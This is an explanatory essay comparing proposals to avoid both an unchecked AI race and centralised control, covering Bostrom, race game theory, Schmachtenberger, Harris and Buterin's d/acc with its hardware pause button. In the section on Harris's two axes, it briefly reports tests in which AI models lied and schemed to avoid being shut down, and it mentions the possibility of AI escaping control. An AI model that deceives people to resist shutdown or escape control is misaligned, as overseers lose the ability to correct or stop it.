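# Proposals for a path between an unchecked AI race and centralised control

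## Why people fear both an unchecked AI race and control by a few

Many people who work on AI governance, the rules, institutions and agreements through which societies try to steer the development and use of AI, fear two outcomes. One is an unchecked race, in which companies or states compete to build stronger AI with no binding limit on speed or risk. The other is centralised control, in which one government, company or agency decides who may build or use advanced AI. These fears lead to opposing policies, because the obvious way to end a race is to create an authority strong enough to stop it, which risks centralised control. Some proposals aim for what Daniel Schmachtenberger, a writer on catastrophic risk, calls a "third attractor", a stable future that avoids both.

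### Basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules programmers wrote by hand. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. As of the end of 2026, American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models, and Chinese developers are their closest rivals. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and nobody can recall these models once copies have spread.

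Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, and researchers count it in operations (FLOP). *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival powers, describes it as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory uses. The laboratory can use it to serve customers, research stronger models or research safety. These uses draw on the same chips, so a laboratory that fears falling behind has a reason to take compute away from safety.

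Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the mental work people are paid for. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, might carry developers quickly from one to the other. In Gan's model of this process, AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every domain in 18 months, and the second half of that progress takes only about three months. By the end, research runs ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and assumed the tenfold speed-up, so neither figure is a measurement. But if progress roughly follows this pattern, institutions will have the least time to react during the most dangerous period.

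### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the dilemma its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Bostrom thinks it was luck that a bomb instead takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons.

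The hypothesis itself says that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
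- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have the usual human spread of motives. Many follow their own interest, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

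A technology could devastate civilisation even if nobody wanted to cause mass destruction. A weapon might let whichever state strikes first win safely, or millions of people might each profit from acts that are slightly harmful alone but ruinous together. A technology might also carry a hidden danger that even careful, well-coordinated people would miss. Bostrom places a race to superintelligence among the cases in which incentives push powerful actors towards harm. A leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who will take greater risks.

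He then asks what could stabilise such a world. Halting technology in general would require something close to an end of invention everywhere. Changing people's motives would do little against easily made weapons. He guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because some would remain. That leaves preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone, together with global governance strong enough to bind states. He pictures this policing as a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour and officers review the feed. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Governments could not safely wait for a vulnerability to appear before building the system, because building it takes years and a vulnerability might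 appear within days.

Bostrom acknowledges that stronger policing and governance would be dangerous. Pervasive surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government would be a single point of failure. He adds that, under the hypothesis, one dominant superpower able to impose order on everyone else in an emergency would be enough. He offers no overall verdict on these measures. The hypothesis gives one reason for them, which is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is, but other reasons may outweigh it.

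Critics have mostly disputed that the danger justifies the remedy. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that policing and world governance respond only after a dangerous technology has appeared. He would have researchers map the space of possible technologies in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He also denies that the apocalyptic residual is fixed, arguing that totalitarian rule radicalises people and so could create some of the destroyers it is meant to catch. His evidence for this is thin, and he names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is growing more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

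Ćirković presents his ideas as additions to Bostrom's framework, and Bostrom accepts targeted measures, such as having a few closely watched suppliers make DNA to order instead of letting anybody own a synthesis machine. Bostrom's stronger claim concerns a *general* ability to survive whatever technologies are invented. The case for watching everybody is therefore strongest when the ingredients of disaster are widely available. For frontier AI, they currently seem scarce. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of the idea that the United States should race to superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that such a project would need huge data centres, which other states could easily observe. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less compute. Inspectors can watch a limited number of data centres without watching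 every citizen, but perhaps only for a time.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that a race can itself end in control by a few. People who argue for racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage over every other military. Whichever company, project leader or security agency controlled the system would have the same advantage over the rest of its own country, which would make a successful coup far more likely. A race adds haste and secrecy, which reduce the time and openness that political oversight needs.

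### Why rivals race when all would prefer not to

In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies spoke in favour of slowing down. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026) observe in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that each firm may reason that if it slows, a rival will press ahead. Game theory offers two simple models of this predicament, which lead to very different advice. The table shows one side's payoffs in each model; the rival faces the same payoffs.

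| Own choice | Rival's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 3 | 4 |
| Race | Restraint | 4 | 3 |
| Race | Race | 1 | 3 |
| Restraint | Race | 0 | 0 |

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma to illustrate one stage of an argument about national self-interest. In its example, a side that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each side therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust does not help, because a side that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

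The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, but can each catch a hare alone. Here each side does best by matching the other, so either mutual restraint or mutual racing can sustain itself. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If the rival keeps to restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, so restraint is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 3/4.

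Verification, meaning any way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement, can change *p*, each side's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back. Suppose that estimate is 60 per cent. Restraint is then worth 2.4, less than the 3 from racing, so both sides race, although both would rather not. If inspections raise the estimate to 80 per cent, restraint is worth 3.2 and both hold back. The payoffs stay the same in this example, whereas enforcement changes them through penalties such as sanctions.

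The threshold depends on four payoffs: *a* for joint restraint, *b* for racing alone, *c* for a joint race and *d* for restraint alone. In a stag hunt, restraint is better when *p*, the probability that the other side also shows restraint, exceeds (*c* − *d*) / (*a* − *b* + *c* − *d*). Katzke and Futerman, who call the game a "trust dilemma", set *a* at 10, *b* at 2, *c* at 1 and *d* at 0, which puts the threshold at one in nine. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But they chose the numbers to illustrate a claim that racing is extremely dangerous, and a government that considers it less dangerous will get a higher threshold or payoffs that make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

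The dispute is largely about whether the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. Any country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so every side cuts safety to the minimum. That result follows almost directly from leaving shared catastrophe out of the formula, and including a modest risk of it can be enough to reverse the result. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes that each side values winning the race 1.5 times as highly as the present balance of power, and that the side that breaks an agreement first has a 75 per cent chance of winning. A perceived catastrophe risk of around 10 per cent could then be enough for both to keep the agreement. This threshold can be reconstructed by counting a loss as zero. Breaking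 the agreement is then worth 1.125 (75 per cent of 1.5), compared with 1 for keeping it, and a one-in-nine chance of catastrophe cancels the difference.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in a fuller model, in which two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When disaster risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm can do better by changing its strategy alone) and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are possible, as in a stag hunt. At high risk, racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium, while restraint can last. The firms in the model count a disaster only as lost profit, and firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find restraint easier. Secrecy makes abandoning restraint more tempting, because a firm that can hide its newest capabilities for a while can build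 a larger lead before its rival responds.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory version of the race, which suggests that players may not respond to risk alone. The payoff is 2 a round when both players act unsafely and 1 when both act safely, so there is no dilemma unless unsafe play carries a risk. Once the maximum risk passes about 13 per cent, safe play by both yields the higher total, but the unsafe move remains the more tempting one in every round. The main finding is that players' position in the race matters.

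Agreement is possible even in a true prisoner's dilemma if the parties can respond to a breach. In Gan's example, compliance is worth 2.5 to each country. A secret advance is worth 3.2 if it goes unanswered, but only 1.0 if the other side discovers it in time and starts racing again. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 per cent. This threshold is low, but deterrence at that level offers limited protection, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, so good monitoring makes restraint possible but not certain.

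Checking that a rival is not building a forbidden system may also reveal the systems it does have. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that this conflict between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is so rare. Katzke and Futerman expect the conflict to rule out arms control for AI in general, because civilian and military uses look nearly alike. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence alone, because superintelligence would be easier to tell apart from ordinary AI and no economy depends on it yet.

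### Four tests for a proposal

The parties a proposal depends on will adopt it only if each would be better off than if they raced, after counting the proposal's costs. In Gan's example, doubling the price of monitoring rules out voluntary cooperation from the first day.

Enforcing a pause requires someone to detect a breach early enough for a response to matter. This gets harder with time, because chips keep accumulating during the pause. In Gan's scenario, a lagging country would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader at the start of the pause, but fewer than six after two years.

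Rules against dangerous AI give power to whoever writes and applies them, and they may also protect the leading companies from competition. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of the 2026 calls for a slowdown have raised this worry.

Lock-in occurs when a decision or a distribution of power becomes very hard to reverse. Bostrom writes that if a pernicious ideology or special interest captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls the extreme case permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and every realistic means of regaining it, possibly while living in material comfort. But reversibility also has a drawback, because if any signatory can leave a pause overnight,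 its rivals have less reason to expect restraint. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is only worthwhile if others do too, that doubt can be enough to restart the race.

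## Schmachtenberger's third attractor and Harris's narrow path

The phrase "third attractor" became known through Rebel Wisdom's two-part video conversation with Schmachtenberger, which began with *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022). In the study of dynamical systems, an attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points, as a ball released on the side of a valley rolls to the bottom. Schmachtenberger thinks civilisation is drifting towards one of two bad attractors, either chaotic breakdown or the oppressive control that people might build to prevent it, so he is looking for a third.

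Schmachtenberger uses the word "metacrisis" for the whole set of ecological, military and technological dangers, which he traces to common causes in the way people compete and make decisions. He singles out AI because armies, companies and governments can use it to pursue all their other goals faster, including the harmful ones.

### How each cure leads to the other failure

*AI and the Meta-Crisis* (Fernando, 2023) summarises the conversation chapter by chapter. The argument begins with the claim that technology increases the power to destroy as well as to create, and gives both powers to more people. Building an atomic bomb took vast resources and rare expertise, but Schmachtenberger expects biotechnology and AI-controlled drones to enable mass killing by small groups that the threat of nuclear retaliation would do little to deter.

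Competition then pushes people to use dangerous technology even if they would rather not. Schmachtenberger calls this a multipolar trap, a many-sided version of the prisoner's dilemma. In a 2023 conversation with the podcaster Nate Hagens, quoted in organism.earth's *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, he says that a technology that gives a competitive advantage "becomes obligate", because those who don't use it lose to rivals who do. Jonah Wilberg's essay *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* adds that competition can eliminate those who refuse to take part. Replacing reckless leaders with careful ones would therefore not be enough, because the careful ones might lose customers or wars to their rivals.

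An obvious response is to watch and restrain everyone who might cause a catastrophe, but this gives whoever runs the system great power over everyone else. Schmachtenberger's example is China, where he sees the state centralising power to contain dangerous technologies. Fernando's version includes some weak evidence, such as Sesame Credit, which is a commercial scoring scheme run by the financial company Ant Group and not a system for preventing catastrophes.

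Schmachtenberger does not think a benevolent dictator would solve the problem. Rulers depend on a small circle of supporters, such as generals and financiers, and a ruler who spends too much on the public may lose them to a rival who offers them more. Other states also put pressure on rulers. But dismantling central control returns the dangerous technology to everyone. The writer Benjamin Life, whose paraphrase appears in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, concludes that the obvious cure for each failure leads to the other. Bostrom weighs mass surveillance and strong global governance as dangerous remedies, whereas Schmachtenberger counts them as the second disaster.

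The step from preventing catastrophe to total control is the least certain part of the argument. Governments restrict some dangerous technologies, such as uranium enrichment, without watching everybody. The nuclear age is also evidence against the idea that only two outcomes are likely, because states have had weapons capable of destroying civilisation for decades and the world as a whole has ended up in neither breakdown nor total control. Schmachtenberger replies that the post-war order worked while only a handful of states held such power, and that it kept the peace partly through economic growth that damaged the environment. His case therefore depends on how widely the newer technologies spread.

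### What the third attractor would contain

In the slides *Metacrisis and AI governance*, Wilberg (2025) defines the third attractor by contrast with the other two. To avoid catastrophe, it would solve coordination problems and make people bear the costs of the harm they cause. To avoid authoritarian rule, it would spread decision-making across the population through institutions that nobody could capture.

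One of Schmachtenberger's more specific mechanisms is forced transparency. Commercial satellite images could show who was polluting, which would make it harder to break an environmental agreement in secret. He also uses Sweden to argue that openness can be a competitive advantage. A government that expects its rivals to discover its secrets anyway has little reason to hide them from its own citizens. Openness then builds trust, exposes corruption and stops departments duplicating each other's work, so other states might copy it to keep up.

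If this is right, competition itself could favour openness. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from one rich country whose high public trust may have made the openness possible. Openness about military AI would also be far riskier than openness about public administration, because it could show a rival what to copy or attack.

Schmachtenberger also wants better methods of collective decision-making. A yes-or-no vote on one proposal often sets one concern against another and divides people. He thinks software could help large groups see how issues connect and draft proposals with fewer losers, and that AI could condense more information than any expert could read. Humans would still make the decisions. Wilberg reports that Schmachtenberger cites Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy as an example.

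These mechanisms are part of a larger argument about goals. In his 2023 conversation with Hagens, *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (transcript at organism.earth), Schmachtenberger argues that no list of measurable targets is safe to give to a very powerful optimiser. War and addiction can raise a country's GDP, and a longer list of indicators would still omit something important. He uses "wisdom" to mean the ability to distinguish what one should do from what would score best on the indicators. He concludes that a group could safely build increasingly general AI only if its own goal were "the thriving of all life in perpetuity". Competing companies and states do not meet that standard, so he wants to restructure institutions and economies so that they choose their goals with wisdom.

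This is hard to turn into a policy. Wilberg, who is sympathetic, observes that metacrisis theory tends not to explore government or corporate proposals in detail. Fernando's summary mentions binding international accords and enforcement, but does not specify who would write the accords, who would enforce them or what would happen to a state that refused to join. Hagens asked whether well-meaning organisations would simply lose to military and corporate AI projects with more compute. Schmachtenberger answered that "it doesn't look good". He hoped enough people inside the race would recognise their mistake and agree to slow down, but admitted that putting his ideas into practice was "a real, real tricky thing".

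### Harris's two axes

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, applied a similar scheme directly to AI in *The Narrow Path*, a TED talk of 9 April 2025. Schmachtenberger had been a guest on Harris's podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, in the episode *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021), and the programme notes call Schmachtenberger a friend and mentor. The campaign group ControlAI uses nearly the same name, "A Narrow Path", for a separate and more detailed plan.

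Harris asks how society should distribute the power of AI and draws two axes. Along the first, "Let It Rip", governments deregulate and developers publish their models, so that every business, laboratory and developing country can use them. He expects this to end in chaos, with widespread fake content, more fraud, easier attacks on critical infrastructure and new biological dangers. Along the second, "Lock It Down", a few trusted companies or states keep the strongest systems under heavy regulation. Harris expects this to end in dystopia, with inescapable surveillance and extreme concentrations of wealth and power.

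The narrow path between them is one on which AI's power is "matched with responsibility at every level". In practice, this seems to mean that people should answer for more as AI lets them do more. Harris does not explain how to measure either side of the match, but he names four early steps:

- Product liability standards, which would make developers answer for harm their systems cause, including in open-source AI.
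- Restrictions on manipulative AI companions for children. These are chatbots that play the part of a friend or fictional character.
- Stronger protection for whistleblowers, some of whom have given up millions of dollars in stock options to warn the public about AI companies.
- Global advocacy against pervasive surveillance.

Harris intends the first two steps to prevent chaos and the others to prevent dystopia. The steps are unusually feasible because a government could begin most of the work alone. But none of them would stop a race, since they don't limit compute or capabilities and don't bind foreign rivals. Liability also works poorly against the worst outcomes. A developer cannot pay for damage that exceeds the company's value, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to stop an anonymous criminal who has already downloaded an open-weight model.

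Harris acknowledges a more basic difficulty: the scheme assumes people can control AI at all. He cites tests in which models lied and schemed to avoid being shut down. Both axes concern who holds AI's power, but if a system escaped control, nobody would hold that power, however many companies had been developing such systems.

### Harris's proposals in 2026

By March 2026 Harris was putting more emphasis on international limits. In an interview with Hagens on the podcast The Great Simplification, he called for clear red lines to keep countries from racing towards AI that humans could not control. He opened by joking that the problem had already been solved, with American and Chinese researchers sharing evidence of how AI could go rogue and their governments signing an agreement. He also imagined limits on spreading AI's power beyond people's ability to use it responsibly.

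Harris also suggested putting commercial pressure on the companies. Customers could consult published safety scorecards and cancel their subscriptions to all but the best performer, while the largest corporations could refuse to buy from developers involved in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. He said ChatGPT had around 50 million paying subscribers and argued that OpenAI needed to show investors growth, so even a modest fall in subscriptions could affect its behaviour. He conceded that boycotts were not enough and that the arms race would continue. Boycotts could even help finance it, because the company that gained the customers would have more money for research.

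In April 2026 Harris spoke of "self-improving governance" with the interviewer Chris Williamson, according to The Singju Post (2026), and discussed the need for global guardrails on the podcast Making Sense (2026). These phrases suggest faster and wider rule-making, but do not specify which institution would do it.

### Three precedents for restraint

Harris gives three cases in which, he says, clarity about a danger led countries to change course: the nuclear test ban, restraint in editing the human germline (making genetic changes that later generations inherit) and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. He concedes that AI is much harder. How much harder depends on how many actors must cooperate, how easily others can detect a breach and what each actor gives up by abstaining. Harris does not compare his examples on these points, and they are less encouraging when compared.

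In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Only three governments had to settle the terms, and radioactive fallout made atmospheric tests difficult to hide. The three governments gave up little because the treaty allowed underground tests, which were harder to monitor. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not join, and both tested in the atmosphere after 1963. A comprehensive ban opened for signature in 1996 has a worldwide monitoring network but had not entered into force almost thirty years later.

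Harris exaggerates when he says that the United States and China coordinated to prevent research on germline editing. They have no treaty against it. Their scientific academies helped to organise a 2015 summit that called clinical use irresponsible for the time being, and each country has its own restrictions. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of twins from edited embryos. Many laboratories had the necessary skills, and the public learned of the experiment only after the births. A Chinese court later sent He to prison. Few scientists have openly followed him, probably in part because states lose little by abstaining. Edited children could not give a country a military or economic advantage for decades, if ever.

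The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best of the three precedents. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, but a few chemical companies made most of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and they could develop substitutes to sell. The agreement restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer members pay for the change. These measures gave countries reasons to join beyond a shared sense of danger. Detection worked, though slowly. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China.

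Frontier AI also has few leading developers. But while other states can observe large data centres, they cannot tell from the outside whether one is serving customers or training a forbidden model. The largest difference is how much companies and governments would give up by abstaining. Harris says that companies see the other risks as nothing compared with the prize of reaching AGI first. Under a ban limited to superintelligence, companies could keep selling weaker AI, much as the chemical makers sold substitutes, but governments would still have to give up a possible military advantage.

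### Objections to the two-outcomes framing

If the two axes in Harris's diagram are independent, a society can be high on both. A government could let everyone download powerful models while using its own to watch the population. A few companies could also combine centralisation with unchecked competition by holding enormous power while racing each other. This objection follows from the diagram and does not come from a published critic. Harris could reply that he calls chaos and dystopia the probable results of each approach, not the only possible ones. Even so, the diagram may mislead people into thinking that moving away from one danger always means moving towards the other.

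Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), make a related criticism of AI debates in general. They compare three manifesto-style texts: one from an institute that warns of extinction, one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate technology, and one from a group concerned with AI's present harms. They argue that such narratives treat AI's course as predetermined and narrow policy discussion to extreme scenarios. They use only one text from each camp and do not analyse Harris. But the first two camps roughly match his two axes, while the third, which defends the right of communities to refuse harmful technology, has no obvious place on his diagram. The criticism applies more to this diagram than to his proposals, because he explicitly rejects inevitability, arguing that a different course is merely "difficult", and his first steps are ordinary regulation.

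Another objection is that the third option is defined mainly by what it avoids. What Is Emerging's *Co-Creating the Third Attractor* (2025) quotes Daniela Bomatter, who lists the term beside "Game B", "Metamodern Society", "the Noosphere" and several other visions of a transformed future. A term that fits so many visions is little help in choosing between them. Life, who admires the idea, writes that naming such a state "is not the same as living there". Schmachtenberger and Harris answer with a saying they attribute to the inventor Charles Kettering, that a problem well stated is half solved. Harris adds that people can commit to finding a path before they see it clearly.

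The negative definition is still useful as a test for more detailed plans. Wilberg applies it to AI governance research, which he thinks has concentrated on preventing uncoordinated catastrophe. Giving equal attention to authoritarian rule would mean more work on subjects such as AI-enabled coups. But even a plan that passes the test needs someone to carry it out. As *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, preventing human extinction by any means requires that the power to do so exist somewhere, "whether centralized or decentralized". Supporters of a third attractor therefore have to explain who would hold that power and what would limit them.

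It is also unclear whether the third state would be stable. Wilberg argues that it counts as an attractor, rather than a utopia, only if the present system could realistically evolve into it. A stable state must also recover from disturbances. If one company broke the rules, something would have to limit its gain before others followed. If advantageous technology becomes obligatory, as Schmachtenberger himself claims, a single defector could unravel the arrangement. The competitive benefits of openness, or rapid detection and penalties, might counteract this, but the Swedish example does not show that they would be strong enough.

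Harris relies most heavily on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He argues that if it were common knowledge that the current path was "insane", the rational choice would be to coordinate on finding another. In the March 2026 interview, Hagens objected that each actor may still do better by defecting. Harris replied that with AI, following this logic soon ruins everyone, so humanity must become mature enough to coordinate. His reply gives rivals a reason to want coordination but does not explain how they would achieve it.

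He makes a better argument elsewhere in the interview, when he says that mass unemployment could bring political upheaval and that racing is therefore not in China's interest either. In the prisoner's dilemma described above, racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint 3. If recognising such dangers led both sides to value racing alone at only 2, the game would become a stag hunt. Even then, restraint would be the better choice only if each side thought the other more than 50 per cent likely to hold back, and a government can know that a race is dangerous without knowing whether its rival will stop.

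Harris's experience with social media also suggests that public clarity can take a long time to produce action. He says he saw the problem in 2013 and that most people recognised it only around 2020, when the documentary *The Social Dilemma* appeared. By March 2026 he counted 35 American states with some form of phone-free school policy, which each state could adopt without waiting for the others.

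## Defensive acceleration, or d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, thinks ordinary people and institutions could do much to prevent catastrophe themselves if they had better means of protection. His programme, defensive acceleration or d/acc, would speed up the development of technologies that protect people, especially those that work without a central authority.

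Buterin (2023) set out the idea in *My techno-optimism*, a month after Marc Andreessen published his manifesto. He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology. He argues that the rise in life expectancy over the past century far outweighs the losses from two world wars, so people die when useful technology is delayed. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit won't by itself lead to the right direction. Solar panels, for instance, became cheap because decades of concern about the climate brought in engineers and research money.

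AI worries Buterin more than any other technology. A superintelligence might kill everyone. AI might also remove the practical limits on tyranny, since rulers have never had enough attention to watch everybody. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and fears that similar methods could let 500 people, or a board of five, control a country. Rulers with an army of robots would also no longer face the risk of soldiers refusing orders.

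The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. "Differential" means advancing some technologies ahead of others, an idea that effective altruists already called differential technology development. "Acceleration" alludes to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology in general to advance faster.

Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* for combining decentralisation, defence and faster progress. People who decentralise AI without favouring defence may escape one particular dictator, but if attack stays easy, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes charge and never leaves. Those who favour defence without decentralising it are exposed to mistakes by the central authority. During Covid, he says, government-funded research may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the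 virus was airborne. Those who want defence without faster progress give up large benefits and fall behind anyone who finds a deniable way to cheat.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defence into the world of atoms, which he splits by scale into physical and biological, and the world of bits. In the digital world, he separates cyber defence, where reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, from information defence, where they often can't. He gives several technologies for each kind, including these:

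- **Physical:** resilient infrastructure. Most deaths from a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so he favours tools that let communities manage without them. The satellite internet service Starlink helped keep Ukraine connected during the war with Russia, although a single American company controls it.
- **Biological:** air filtering, which slows the spread of airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet.
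- **Cyber:** zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A passport holder could prove that they were a citizen of some country without revealing which citizen, so a website could block fake accounts without tracking real people.
- **Information:** Community Notes, a system on the social network X that attaches corrections to posts. It favours notes that users across the political spectrum approve of, so no central fact-checker has to decide what is true.

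In his 2025 essay, Buterin imagines how people might use such tools in a 2042 pandemic. An update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus. Filters are already cleaning the air, and hospitals expect to make a vaccine from open-source instructions within weeks. Only 60 per cent of people follow the advice to wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if infected, but that is enough to shrink the outbreak. The numbers are invented, but the scenario shows Buterin's political aim: he hopes better passive protection will leave governments with less need to compel people.

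Much of this work needs no new law or treaty, so people can start without waiting for their rivals to agree. Balvi, a fund associated with Buterin, already supports research on air quality and vaccines and requires the results to be open source. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin on its podcast, has pointed listeners to a start-up programme called "def/acc".

Funding is a harder problem, because clean air and secure free software benefit people who never pay for them, and Buterin admits that avoiding central control frustrates many ordinary business models. He helped to develop quadratic funding, which distributes a pool of money, favouring projects with many small donors. Critics found that it became a popularity contest and neglected important work that few people see. In his newer scheme, deep funding, human jurors answer small comparative questions, such as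 which of two projects did more for a third. Competing AI models then fill in the remaining comparisons, and the final answer combines the models in the way that best fits the jurors' judgements. Even if this works well, it only improves how money is divided, and somebody still has to provide it.

### Mountains and free government

Buterin's most ambitious claim is that conditions favouring defence help free societies survive, because a small community can then resist a would-be conqueror and power can stay spread out. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

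Buterin's main example is Switzerland. Its provinces, called cantons, hold much of the power, referendums settle major decisions, and he says many locals do not know who the president is. He attributes some of this to good political strategy, but much of it to mountains that make the country hard to invade. He also cites the hill peoples of Zomia, a highland region of Asia, who kept their independence partly because of the terrain. He thinks the open Eurasian steppe produced the opposite kind of politics.

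Buterin's claim that defensive advantages support freedom is plausible, but he chose the cases to illustrate it. Afghanistan is also mountainous and hard to conquer, and it is not free. Good defences protect a government from outsiders however it treats its own people. Buterin recognises part of this problem when he writes that he wants defence like Switzerland's, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castles were defensive, but only lords could afford them, and everybody outside the walls depended on those lords. Whether a technology supports freedom depends on who can own and run it, as well as on whether it favours defence. By this standard, an air filter, which a school can buy, does better than a national missile shield.

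### Liability and the soft pause

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that AGI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years later, in which case somebody would have to slow the dangerous technology down as well as build defences. There would be time to build all these defences if strong AI were 50 years away. The 2025 essay therefore considers what regulation Buterin would support if the risk were high and perhaps five years remained.

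He is wary of rules that fit only current technology. California's bill SB-1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for only $6 million. He also thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt them from regulation.

His first choice is liability. Users decide what to do with a model, so if they had to pay for the damage it caused, they would prefer AI that reliably follows their intentions. Since some users could never pay for a catastrophe, he would also hold liable the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He then makes a less familiar suggestion, that the owners of any equipment an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe should be liable too. Data centres and laboratories would then have a reason to improve their security, whoever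 built the AI.

This would do more for defence than Harris's proposed product liability, which applies only to developers. But it would also make a hospital pay for having been hacked, and small organisations might not be able to afford either the security or the damages. Buterin accepts that liability does not solve the problem of militaries and other actors above the law.

If he became convinced that something more forceful was necessary, he would choose "a global 'soft pause' button on industrial-scale hardware", as quoted by Bitcoinist. The goal is to be able to cut the world's available compute by about 90–99 per cent for 1–2 years at a critical period. He believes a year of emergency effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

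Buterin describes one way to build such a button:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip into new industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each issue a digital signature. Nobody else can forge it, but any of the chips can check it.
3. The hardware keeps running only if its chip receives all three signatures.
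4. If one body withholds its signature, the hardware stops everywhere.

The signatures would not be tied to any particular device, so the same set would keep all the machines running, and the three bodies could not shut down one country's data centres while sparing another's. The chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a shared public record, which would make it harder to pass them secretly to a favoured army.

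This is a clever limit on favouritism, because the bodies could only stop everything or nothing. But since every signature is necessary, a single body that was captured, hacked or mistaken could switch off most of the world's AI, along with any hospital or power grid that relied on it. Requiring only two of the three signatures would prevent that, but then two bodies would have to agree before anyone could pause AI in a real emergency.

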